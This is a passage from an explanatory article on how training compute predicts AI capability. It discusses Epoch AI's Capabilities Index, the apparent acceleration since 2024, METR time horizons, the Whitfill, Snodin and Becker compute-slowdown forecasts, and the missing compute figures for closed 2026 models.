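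Training compute may become a better guide to scores again. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at one hundredth of the compute budget would equal the rest of the budget after eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected that developers could sustain this growth for little more than a year, after which further gains would again require more total compute.

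### Faster progress since 2024

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. If compute alone drove the scores, the Index should have risen at a steady rate while compute grew at a steady rate. Since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

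If scores rise 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer relying only on compute would have to use about 33 times as much each year to gain 14 points. Estimates from the different Llama families range from about 20 to 130 times. The largest training runs have grown only four- or fivefold a year, so most of the recent gain must have come from something else.

The pace changed in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, so the dates do not quite fit the obvious explanation that reasoning models caused it. The Index scores suggest that slow progress over the previous year also contributed to the apparent acceleration. GPT-4 had 126.2 points in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, which took the lead eleven months later, had 126.5. A line fitted up to that point was therefore unusually flat, and even a return to the earlier pace would have looked like an acceleration. Scores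 from before 2023 are also very uncertain.

When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported a sudden change in slope 38% of the time on average. This acceleration is still worth taking seriously for two reasons. First, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several kinds of curve by how well they predict data held out of the fit, and finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. Second, Ho and colleagues made a forecast by extending the trend up to September 2024, and it was slightly too low for the following year. Every model that raised the frontier in that year was a reasoning model.

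They describe that miss as slight, even though they chose the worst possible moment to cut off the data. Extrapolating the trend in scores over time produced a smaller error than extrapolating from compute alone would have, for the same reason that Steinhardt's MMLU forecast for 2023 did well.

### Time horizons

Model scores on benchmarks eventually approach the maximum, so METR measures models by time horizon, which has no fixed maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) estimates GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes. The paper refits METR's data with new statistical models and disputes METR's estimation method.

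Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link horizons to compute. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which take compute of their own, E. Their derivation runs as follows:

1. The horizon's growth rate equals γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.
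2. After a short adjustment, A grows in proportion to E. The constant of proportionality is λ/β, where λ measures how much experiments speed up progress and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
3. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, the horizon grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of that total.

So if research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at half that rate they would double about every fourteen months.

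The argument requires γ to be constant. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because each developer used the same methods at every size. They measured the Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation in horizons within each group of results.

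The horizons rose more slowly for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suspected this happened because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest one with too little data. When they used the Chinchilla formula to convert each model's compute into the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, the share of variation explained rose to 94.9%. A formula with diminishing returns fits slightly better, at 97.2%, so some of the flattening may be real. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

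Their estimate of γ is 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale explains 85% of the variation in METR's horizons, and combining that relation with their Llama slopes gives a similar factor, roughly 3 to 5. With compute growing four- to fivefold a year, a γ of 0.454 implies that compute alone would double the horizon every 11 to 13 months. The horizon has actually doubled every seven months, which leaves a large part of the growth to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, close to the published threefold estimate, though with an interval from 2 to 37.

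This model also accounts for GPT-5 better than a forecast based on the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop it, because spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Total compute therefore probably increased along with capability.

The model explains the acceleration less well. It assumes that horizons have grown at a constant rate, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that their growth became 40% faster around October 2024. If γ is fixed, either growth in research compute must have sped up by a similar proportion, or algorithms must have improved for some reason other than more experiments. The invention of reasoning models looks like an algorithmic improvement of this second kind.

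The forecasts are mostly useful for predicting what happens if compute growth slows. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues predict that a model will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the returns to compute diminish as the better-fitting formula implies, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. These forecasts assume that compute limits research and that AI systems do not speed up algorithmic progress by doing the research themselves. If they did, horizons could keep rising while compute growth slowed.

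### The missing compute figures

Nobody outside the companies can properly repeat these tests on the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers do not disclose training compute. A commenter on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The Index lists scores for many models released in 2026, including Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 points in June, but a regression also needs each model's training compute. Estimating that compute from benchmark scores would make the test circular.

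Even if developers disclosed all the compute they used, it would be unclear how much to count toward each model. Developers sometimes use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. Ho and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding such models from their estimate of algorithmic progress. This is harder to do when developers don't reveal which models were trained this way.

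Open models are the practical alternative, since outsiders can often calculate their compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. The LessWrong contributor calculated the figure for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 this way, using 15 trillion tokens and 30 to 37 billion active parameters for each. But open models are mostly smaller than the closed ones whose abilities people want to predict, so testing on them again provides little evidence about larger amounts of compute.

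In September 2025 Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, because post-training would become too large to expand cheaply. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but someone must estimate its training compute before that expectation can be checked.
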